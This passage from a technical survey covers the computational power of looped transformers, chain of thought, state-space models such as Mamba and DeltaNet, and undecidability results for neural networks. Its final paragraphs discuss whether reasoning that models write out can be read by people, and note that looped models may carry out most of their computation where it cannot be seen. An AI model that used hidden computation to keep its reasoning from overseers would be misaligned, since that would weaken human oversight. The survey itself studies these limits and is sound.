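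*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings. A task's level in the hierarchy predicted which networks would generalise to inputs unlike those in training. Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks above the regular level, while LSTMs solved both regular tasks and tasks that need a counter. These results fit the finite-precision analysis by Weiss and colleagues much better than they fit the universality proof. Limited precision can't explain every failure, though, because a 32-bit number can hold a stack of 12 symbols. If a network fails on inputs shorter than 12 symbols, the problem is more likely to be training.

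### Serial tasks with and without a chain of thought

Li and colleagues tested their theorem about chains of thought on three tasks that they expected to require serial work. One was composing permutations of five objects, and another was evaluating a circuit gate by gate. The third, iterated squaring, starts with a number r and squares it n times, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. For r = 2 and p = 11, four squarings give

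2 → 4 → 5 → 3 → 9,

and the chain of thought consists of these intermediate values. For comparison, they included addition modulo a small number, which a shallow network can do in parallel.

The transformers had vectors of length 512, eight attention heads and various numbers of layers. For each task and each input length, a separate network trained for a million steps on 64 fresh examples per step.

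A chain of thought gives the network more serial depth, but it also provides more training labels. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained some networks with "hints", which meant predicting the same intermediate results in a single pass, without reading them back as input.

Without chain of thought, accuracy on permutations mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Shallow networks solved the task well when they used chain of thought, and a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. Chain of thought also beat both hints and direct answers on circuits, especially at small depths. Shallow networks with hints could do modular addition at moderate lengths, but chain of thought was better on long inputs.

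The extra labels therefore don't explain why the chain helps. But not every failure without a chain comes from the TC0 limit. In the squaring task, p and r are below 1,000, so there are about 168,000 possible pairs. For each pair, the sequence of squares eventually repeats. A network with a fixed number of layers could in principle store these sequences in a table, count the squarings and look up the answer. The table would be very large for a network of this size, and training might never produce it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task doesn't exactly meet the conditions under which cryptographers assume it is hard.

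A chain counted as correct only if the network predicted every token correctly, given the correct tokens before it. A network that does this would also generate the whole chain correctly by itself under greedy decoding, so the scores account for any errors that accumulate at that length. But each length had its own network, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can handle longer inputs than it saw in training.

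### How much depth trained networks need

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the required depth grows with input length. They trained unlooped transformers to compose lists of permutations from the same set of 60 permutations of five objects that He and colleagues used. The training set had 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, with each position labeled with the correct composition so far. They recorded the last position at which each network was at least 95% accurate and kept the best of several runs.

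With vectors of length 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit the line

number of layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where n is the number of permutations. With six layers and a width w between 128 and 1,024, they fit

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

The fitted lines give these lengths:

| Layers | Width | Permutations composed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 9 |
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
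| 18 | 512 | 132 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

Doubling the width lets a network compose about seven more permutations, while adding about five layers doubles the number it can compose. If the width trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to compose 313 permutations.

Merrill and Sabharwal's unlooped construction needs about four layers each time the number of permutations doubles. The trained networks need more per doubling, so Merrill and Sabharwal describe them as perhaps slightly wasteful. But at the lengths tested, the trained networks are shallower than the construction, which needs 41 layers for 313 permutations. If both trends continued, the construction would become shallower only beyond about 67 million permutations. The trained networks must therefore use a different method, perhaps one that composes more than two neighbours per layer. The exact numbers also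 depend on the training setup, since the four-layer networks of He and colleagues could compose about 30 permutations.

Xu and Sato trained looped transformers and compared them with chains of thought on four tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 8 chain steps | 32 chain steps | 64 chain steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
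| Connectivity in a graph of size 32 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The permutation task shows the effect of too little depth most clearly. Composing 64 permutations in pairs takes six rounds, and four rounds are enough for only 16. Composing part of a random list gives no information about the result for the whole list, so accuracy stays at chance, 1 in 120 or 0.8%, until the network has enough loops. Other tasks allow partial solutions, so accuracy rises more gradually.

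The results for short chains also depend on how the networks learn to skip steps. Xu and Sato tried training on a selection of steps from the full chain and removing steps gradually, and reported the better of the two results. On connectivity and edit distance, the longest chain was more accurate than eight loops.

Networks with the same theoretical power can also differ in how easy they are to train. Xu and Sato found looped transformers easier to train than Coconut, so they used only looped transformers in their experiments. Even then, they had to introduce some tasks in order of difficulty.

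### Loops compared with separate layers

A looped block has fewer weights than an unlooped network of the same depth. To test how much this matters, Saunshi and colleagues compared a looped block with the same block used once and with an unlooped network of equal depth.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% with 12 loops | 100.0% with 12 layers |
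| Following 32 hops in a text of 256 letters | 49.0% | 99.5% with 6 loops | 99.6% with 6 layers |
| School-style maths problems in symbols | 24.5% | 73.2% with 8 loops | 73.2% with 8 layers |

If the trained block followed one hop per loop, six loops would cover only six hops in the hop task. The block must therefore combine hops, much as the connectivity construction joins two short routes into a longer one.

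On the maths problems, accuracy was 52.3% with two loops, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. Eight separate layers, with eight times as many weights, did no better than one layer looped eight times, so a lack of weights doesn't explain the remaining errors.

The addition networks trained on lists of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers. The layer with 12 loops also reached 99.9% on lists of 24 numbers, a length within the training range but not in the training data.

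Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. Each of the others had a block of 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers, which ran either once or enough times to reach a depth of 24. The looped models predicted text better than models that ran a block of the same size once, but worse than the 24-layer model.

On 19 downstream tasks, looping helped much more with reasoning than with recalling facts. This makes sense because the model has to store facts in its weights, and looping adds no weights. On reasoning tasks, the looped models came close to the 24-layer model and sometimes did better, and accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth. Saunshi and colleagues also trained an unlooped model with a penalty that pushes its layers to be similar. This improved reasoning without making text prediction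 worse.

In 2025 Geiping and colleagues tested a language model that repeats a block between separate initial and final layers, to spend more computation on reasoning problems at test time. Xu and Sato list the looped Ouro language models by Zhu and colleagues, also from 2025, among those with competitive performance. But good benchmark scores at the loop counts used in training don't show that a model can carry out a longer computation when it gets more loops.

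### Generalising to longer inputs

A network that learns to add numbers of up to 20 digits may have learned one step that works at any length, or a method that only works up to 20 digits. Fan and colleagues tried to get looped transformers to learn the general step.

RASP-L is a small programming language for operations that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform on inputs of any length. It has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported that transformers generalise well to longer inputs on tasks with a RASP-L program, such as counting and sorting, but poorly on parity, addition and copying text with repeated symbols, for which no such program is known.

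Fan and colleagues show that all three of these tasks have a short RASP-L program if the program can run repeatedly. For example, it can add two binary numbers by splitting them into a sum without carries and a separate row of carries:

| Loop | First number | Second number | Sum without carries | Carries, moved one place left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011 | 001 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 | 000 | 100 |
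| 3 | 000 | 100 | 100 | 000 |

Each loop adds the last two entries of the row above. After three loops no carries remain, and the answer to 3 + 1 is 100, which is 4 in binary. Adding two n-digit numbers takes at most n + 1 loops. Parity and copying take one loop per symbol.

The training data contain only inputs, answers and the number of loops to use. For parity, the training algorithm checks the answer after seven loops for a 7-bit input and after eight loops for an 8-bit input. The same block has to work in both cases, which favours a block that handles one symbol per loop. The network has no positional encoding, and each loop receives the original input again so that the network can't lose it.

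With more loops, the trained networks solved longer inputs than they had seen in training, and they generalised better than the baselines. Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer transformers didn't even fit their training data on parity. The two experiments differ in several ways, but they suggest that a step-by-step method can be easier to learn than a shallow one.

The loop count is a considerable hint, because it specifies how long the algorithm should run. On a new input, someone has to supply the count, or the network has to compute when to stop. To choose a stopping point, Fan and colleagues try every count up to a maximum and pick the one at which the network is most confident in its output.

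Training evaluates the output only after the prescribed number of loops, so extra loops can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The SUBLEQ processor avoids this with a final instruction that leaves its memory unchanged, but a trained block may have nothing equivalent. High confidence in an output doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped at the right time.

A chain of thought doesn't guarantee generalisation either. Fan and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which transformers trained with chains of thought failed even at simple addition when the inputs were longer.

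*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) compares looped and single-pass attention on sequences from an artificial language, with 5,000 test sequences for each length. Looped attention was more accurate on sequences longer than those in training. But the longer test sets contained few or no simple sequences, so they differed in more than length. The paper predicts a clearer decline in accuracy with length on more general data.

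### Precision limits and accumulated errors

A number format can rule out one method but still allow others. LLaMA 2, a language model with a context of 4,096 tokens, uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has no number between 256 and 258. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. This makes it harder to count by averaging over the text, but a model that writes down a running count doesn't need such an average.

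Small errors can cause long computations to fail even when the network has learned the right step. If each step is correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others, all 1,000 steps of a computation are correct only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires an error rate of about 1 in 9,500 steps.

In a chain of thought, small deviations in the model's vectors disappear when it chooses a token, as long as it still chooses the right one, but a wrong token stays in the text. A loop passes the deviations to the next iteration, and they can grow unless the block corrects them, as the staircase function does in the SUBLEQ processor. Training does not necessarily produce such a correction.

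In the arithmetic experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the agent calls a language model twice per operation, so an expression with 30 operations takes 60 calls. The agent writes each result into its memory, so a wrong result makes every later step that uses it wrong too. If each call were 99% reliable, the agent would get the whole expression right only 55% of the time. Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors with GLM4.5-air, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation and 66 from computing the result incorrectly.

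Even so, the agent beat a single response on long expressions. It also had a larger budget, up to 512 tokens per call compared with 1,024 for the whole single response. But only 11 of GLM4.5-air's 352 failed single responses were cut off or badly formatted, so the token limit does not directly explain most of the failures.

Qiao and colleagues also gave GLM4.5-air and Qwen3-8B eight attempts at each expression and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Even by this measure, the accuracy of single responses fell towards zero on the longest expressions. Independent random slips would not produce this result, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time should be right at least once in eight attempts about 94% of the time.

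These models can often perform the individual operations correctly, since the agent uses the same weights. In a single response, they must also organise the steps and track the intermediate results, and their training has not made them reliable at this for long expressions.

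## When a simple repeated step limits the whole network, and when it does not

Many networks in these proofs repeat a very simple step. It is tempting to conclude that the whole network must be limited too, or at least easy to understand. That argument has three premises:

1. A single step can do only simple things.
2. What one step can't do, many steps can't do either.
3. Anyone who understands one step can work out the result of many.

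The first premise is often true. It implies that the network is limited if the second premise also holds, and that the network is easy to understand if the third does.

The second premise is false in general. The universal network of Siegelmann and Sontag only adds weighted inputs and clips the sums, and the SUBLEQ processor only subtracts and jumps, yet both can run any program. Two clipped neurons are enough to see how repetition adds something new. The function

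T(x) = σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1)

rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 in another. Applying T twice gives two such peaks, made of four straight pieces. Applying it ten times gives 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces. Without clipping, a step has the form x → ax + b, and a million repetitions still give a single straight line.

A restriction on one step therefore limits the whole network only if repetition preserves it. Repeating a linear step always gives another linear function, but if the step also clips its values, so that its graph has a few straight pieces, repeating it can give a function with many more pieces.

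### Recurrences that are linear in the state

State-space models are recurrent designs that researchers proposed as alternatives to transformers. Each layer updates its state by

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

where the matrices A and B may depend on the input xᵢ but not on the state. Nonlinear functions come between layers, never inside the recurrence. Writing b for Bx, two updates combine into one of the same form:

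A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

A computer can therefore merge the updates in pairs, as with the cup rearrangements, so such models train quickly on long texts. Clipped updates are harder to merge because the combined function can have more pieces than either of the original functions.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba stay within TC0 at logarithmic precision. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so an input's effect after k steps depends on Aᵏ, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute powers of a fixed-size matrix. Mamba's matrix Aᵢ depends on the input but is diagonal, so it only multiplies each coordinate of the state by a number. The product of these matrices is therefore a separate product of ordinary numbers for each coordinate, which the same kind of circuit can compute.

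So neither design can follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements with a fixed number of layers, unless TC0 equals NC1. Gu and colleagues claimed in 2021 that linear state-space models can simulate recurrent networks in general. Their claim is consistent with this limit because they allowed infinitely many layers, and every layer adds another nonlinear function.

The limit also covers tasks that look different, such as tracking a chess game. Merrill and colleagues place a black rook and four black queens on the first five squares of Black's back row. Twelve legal moves, half of them waiting moves by the white king, can swap two of these pieces. Determining whether the rook is back on its own square after a long game is therefore a version of the five-cup problem, provided the record gives only the start and target square of each move. Standard chess notation also names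 the piece, which may make the task easier.

"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" tested the prediction on three tasks with 60 elements each: adding modulo 60, composing the 60 even permutations of five objects, and a third task where order matters but constant-depth circuits are enough. It recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy at each sequence length. A recurrent network with a nonlinear update needed one layer at every length tested. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both tasks where order matters. The TC0 limit can't explain the result on the third task, because that task is in TC0. Either these designs can't express all of TC0, or training doesn't find the shallow solution.

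### Changing the step

Either of two changes to the step removes the TC0 limit. One is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, such as one that keeps only the sign of each coordinate. A single layer can then simulate any finite automaton, but it is less clear how to run the updates in parallel.

The other change keeps the recurrence linear but lets each input symbol select a full matrix. The model can then simulate a finite automaton by using a state vector with a single 1 that marks the current state. Each symbol's matrix moves that 1 to the next state. Pairs of updates can still be merged. Merrill and colleagues trained a model of this kind, and it learned all three tasks with one layer. But full matrices take a lot of memory and computation. With a state of 1,000 coordinates, each token needs a matrix with a million entries.

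DeltaNet uses matrices that take less memory but are still not diagonal. It multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, where the vector k has length 1 and both k and the number β depend on the token. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps two coordinates of the state.

The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, so the matrix can shrink the state's component along k but can't reverse its sign. Suppose the state is a single number h and the input is a long row of ones, each of which updates h → ah + b with a ≥ 0. Over the whole row, h either never decreases or never increases. At finite precision it eventually stops changing, so it can't keep track of whether the number of ones is odd or even. With a = −1 and b = 0, a state that starts at 1 keeps track by alternating between −1 and 1.

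*Yggdrasil* (2026) reports that, at finite precision, state-space models with non-negative gates recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that need no counting modulo a number. Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that products of DeltaNet-style matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 are enough to recognise every regular language. *Yggdrasil* instead proposes that each layer select one transition from a stored collection, and claims that this covers every finite automaton.

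In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model that allows these negative eigenvalues. Three of every four layers are DeltaNet layers with an added decay factor, and the fourth uses attention. According to the paper, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use similar recurrent layers without the negative eigenvalues. The hybrid matched the accuracy of a comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on a broad multiple-choice test after training on 49% fewer tokens. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the eigenvalues, because the transformer has no recurrent layers.

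Attention makes up for a different weakness, the fixed size of a recurrent layer's memory. A recurrent layer in this model stores about 550,000 numbers however long the text is, so it struggles to copy or recall long passages. A full attention layer of similar size stores about 268 million for 32,000 tokens. Merrill and colleagues also show that the hybrid can express some code-evaluation problems that neither kind of layer can express alone.

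### How far linear recurrences can go

Better matrices let a linear recurrence compute more, but only up to a limit. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) place every linear recurrence in a class called PNC1. Circuits in this class have logarithmic depth and gates that add, subtract or multiply whole numbers, and they accept an input if the final number is positive. PNC1 contains NC1 and lies inside L.

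The next table compares the depth of ordinary circuits with two-input gates that can simulate each type of network. The function log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach about 1, so it grows extremely slowly.

| Update | Class | Circuit depth, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| S4 and Mamba | TC0 | log n |
| Matrices that move and rescale coordinates | NC1 | log n |
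| DeltaNet and RWKV-7 | PNC1 | log n · log* n |
| Nonlinear, logarithmic precision | L | (log n)² |
| Nonlinear, polynomial precision | P | No power of log n, unless NC = P |

For a million tokens, log n is about 20 and (log n)² is about 400. Merrill and colleagues put the extra factor for DeltaNet and RWKV-7 at only 3, and they consider these linear designs almost as easy to run in parallel as transformers.

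DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve some of the hardest problems in PNC1. One is to multiply a list of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and check whether the top left entry of the product is positive. The product of n matrices can have entries as large as 3^(n − 1), so a thousand matrices can require about 1,600 bits per entry. With that much precision, a linear recurrence can do more than a finite automaton. The construction uses four layers, three of which break the matrices into factors of the form the design allows.

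Nonlinear updates can go further even at logarithmic precision. Suppose each point in a graph has at most one outgoing edge, and the input lists the edges in order of their starting points. To find out whether a route leads from 1 to 6, a network only has to remember the current point:

| Edge read | Current point afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 3 |
| 2 → 5 | 3 |
| 3 → 4 | 4 |
| 4 → 6 | 6 |

The network changes its state only if the edge starts at the current point. This comparison between state and input isn't linear, and the number of possible points grows with the graph, so a fixed-size matrix can't hold a table of every case. The problem is complete for L, so no linear recurrence can solve it unless every problem in L has much shallower circuits than anyone has found.

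Merrill and colleagues trained networks on graphs with up to 100 points and tested them on graphs with up to 300. All did well on graphs with up to 100 points. On larger graphs, only the nonlinear network stayed close to perfect, while DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and the transformer got much worse. However, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did well on products of 3 × 3 matrices, in line with the theory. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to nonlinear updates for language modelling, with a matrix as the state.

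### Neural GPUs without communication or edges

A highly nonlinear step can also limit the network. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2016, arranges its state as a grid of cells, each holding a vector. At every step, each cell computes a new vector from its own vector and those of nearby cells, using the same weights everywhere. Gates control how much of the old vector each cell keeps.

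Pérez and colleagues prove that the Neural GPU is Turing complete with unlimited precision. They place the input in a column of cells, one symbol per cell, and simulate a recurrent network that moves along it. At step t, cell t combines its symbol with the state from the previous cell. When the state reaches the last cell, that cell continues the computation for as long as needed. One cell per input symbol is enough, because the digits of the vectors store the Turing machine's tape.

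If each cell updates its vector using only that vector's previous value, the cells never exchange information. The network's answer comes from the last cell, so it depends only on the last input symbol. The network therefore can't distinguish ab from bb, however complicated the update is and however often it runs.

The other change joins the ends of the grid, so that the first and last cells become neighbours. If the input is a row of identical symbols, every cell starts with the same vector and the same surroundings, so all the cells remain identical after every step. Four a's and five a's therefore give the same output however many steps the network runs, and the network can't compute whether the input length is odd or even. In the Turing-complete version, zeros surround the grid, so the cells at the ends have different neighbours from the rest, and this difference can spread inwards.

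In both cases, a property of the starting state survives every step. If the cells don't communicate, the last cell never receives information about the other symbols. On a ring, a pattern that repeats around the ring still repeats after each step. More steps therefore don't help, but a small change to the step can remove the limit completely.

### Questions about networks that no program can answer

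Universality makes some simple questions about networks undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag give an example: will a given neuron ever reach 0?

Suppose a program could answer this for every network with rational weights and every rational starting state. It could then decide whether any machine M halts on any input w:

1. Construct the network that simulates M, and encode w as a stack in its starting state. Its halting neuron h is 0 until M halts and then switches to 1.
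2. Add a neuron z that starts at 1 and has the update z⁺ = σ(1 − h).
3. Ask the program whether z ever reaches 0.

As long as h is 0, z stays at 1. If M halts after 100 steps, h switches on at about update 400, and z is 0 one update later. If M never halts, z is always 1. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Siegelmann and Sontag point out that it is also undecidable whether a network with the update x⁺ = σ(Ax + c) ever settles. Researchers have proposed such networks as memories, where the starting state is a pattern to look up and the final state is the answer. One can prove the result by adding a neuron g that starts at 0 and has the update g⁺ = σ(g + h). Once M halts, g stays at 1, and strong negative connections from g can force all the other neurons to 0, so the network stops changing. If M never halts, the ring counter in the simulation keeps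 passing its 1 around, so the network never settles.

Both questions are decidable for threshold neurons because the network is a finite automaton. For purely linear neurons, Siegelmann and Sontag say only that the question about reaching 0 appears decidable, based on a widely held conjecture. Clipping combines a linear function with two thresholds, but it makes both questions undecidable.

### Comparing a network with an automaton

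One way to interpret a recurrent network is to extract a finite automaton that behaves the same way. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no program can check, for every recurrent ReLU language model, whether an extracted automaton matches it exactly.

Their automaton has one state. At each step it either writes an a or stops, each with probability ½, so it writes exactly n a's with probability 1/2^(n + 1). The network simulates a Turing machine and uses the value of the halting neuron as its score for writing another a. Its score for stopping is always 0. Until the machine halts, both scores are 0, so each option has probability ½. When the halting neuron switches on, the score for a becomes 1. With the base-2 version of softmax that Marzouk and de la Higuera use, the probability of writing another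 a then rises to 2/(2 + 1) = ⅔. The network therefore matches the automaton if and only if the machine never halts.

Therefore, no program can compute the exact distance between a network and an automaton, for any measure of distance that is 0 only when they match. A program can compare them approximately if each model's probabilities add up to 1 over all finite strings. To find out whether the two ever differ by more than 0.01 on a string, it can compare their probabilities one string at a time until the strings checked account for at least 99% of each model's probability. Every remaining string has a probability of at most 0.01 in both models, so the difference can't exceed 0.01. However, Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that no program can decide whether a given ReLU model's probabilities add up to 1.

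Comparing a network with an automaton can be hard even if the network is trivial. In another proof, the network has two hidden neurons and no memory, but the automaton encodes a logical formula. It is NP-hard to decide whether the network's and the automaton's probabilities differ by more than a given amount on strings up to a given length.

### What undecidability leaves possible

Running a network for a limited number of steps can answer questions about those steps. For example, 1,000 updates are enough to show whether a neuron reaches 0 within 1,000 updates. But a limit that takes only 40 digits to write can be far too many steps to run. For this reason, Marzouk and de la Higuera find that comparing a network with an automaton up to a given length is EXP-hard, which means no program can do it in polynomial time in every case. A run also covers only one input, and with a vocabulary of 100,000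 tokens, there are 10 to the power 5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

Undecidability is also a property of a whole class of questions, and a particular question in that class can still be easy. For example, if the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to less than 1, each update brings any two states closer together. The network then approaches the same fixed point from every starting state, which can be proved in a few lines. But the questions can be undecidable even for a single network. The starting state of a universal network with fixed weights can encode any machine and input, so no program can predict all of that network's runs.

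A network with fixed precision and no growing memory is a finite automaton, so all these questions are decidable in principle, though the number of states is a problem in practice.

Even very small systems can be universal, so universality is also weak evidence of ability. Rule 110 is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both of its neighbours are all 1. Matthew Cook proved that this system can simulate any Turing machine, given an endless row and a suitable starting pattern. To make Rule 110 translate German, someone would first have to write a translation program and encode it in the starting pattern. For a language model to do the same, training has to find suitable weights.

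### Reading one step and predicting many

The third premise equates understanding a rule with predicting its results. This is nearly true for a linear recurrence with a fixed matrix. To find the state after a million steps, one can square the matrix about 20 times and multiply some of the results. This shortcut works because each step is linear, which also limits what the recurrence can compute.

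For nonlinear networks with polynomial precision, the P-completeness result of Merrill and colleagues rules out a comparable parallel shortcut that works in all cases, unless NC equals P. Even knowing the rule exactly may not help if the starting state is uncertain, because repetition can amplify errors, as it does in the base-4 stacks. With the one-line function T from the start of this section, an error of one part in ten billion can grow to most of the range from 0 to 1 after 33 steps.

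A network's computation can be long and still easy to understand. Marzouk and de la Higuera call the trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability unavoidable, but they measure interpretability by how hard it is to extract a finite automaton from the network. No finite automaton can check whether a string of any length consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, but anyone who knows that a network does this by counting the letters can predict its answer without running it.

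The forum post *[Linkpost] The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* suggests that architectures with weak forward passes can be more transparent, and connects this with research on externalised reasoning, the text that language models write while they reason. A model that can do little in a single pass has to write down intermediate results, where people can read them. Unless TC0 equals NC1, the TC0 limit forces a model with a fixed number of layers to do this on long serial tasks. It doesn't do so on short ones, and it doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes.

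Loops weaken the argument further. Most of the steps in Zhou and Lu's looped transformer do not appear in its visible tokens, and Zhou and Lu conjecture that the visible tokens of practical reasoning models may also reflect only part of the computation. They stress that they have no experiments supporting this and make no claim about deployed models. They also suggest setting the loop count as an explicit budget for hidden computation. Multiplying that budget by the number of tokens would give the number of times the block ran, but would not show what it computed.
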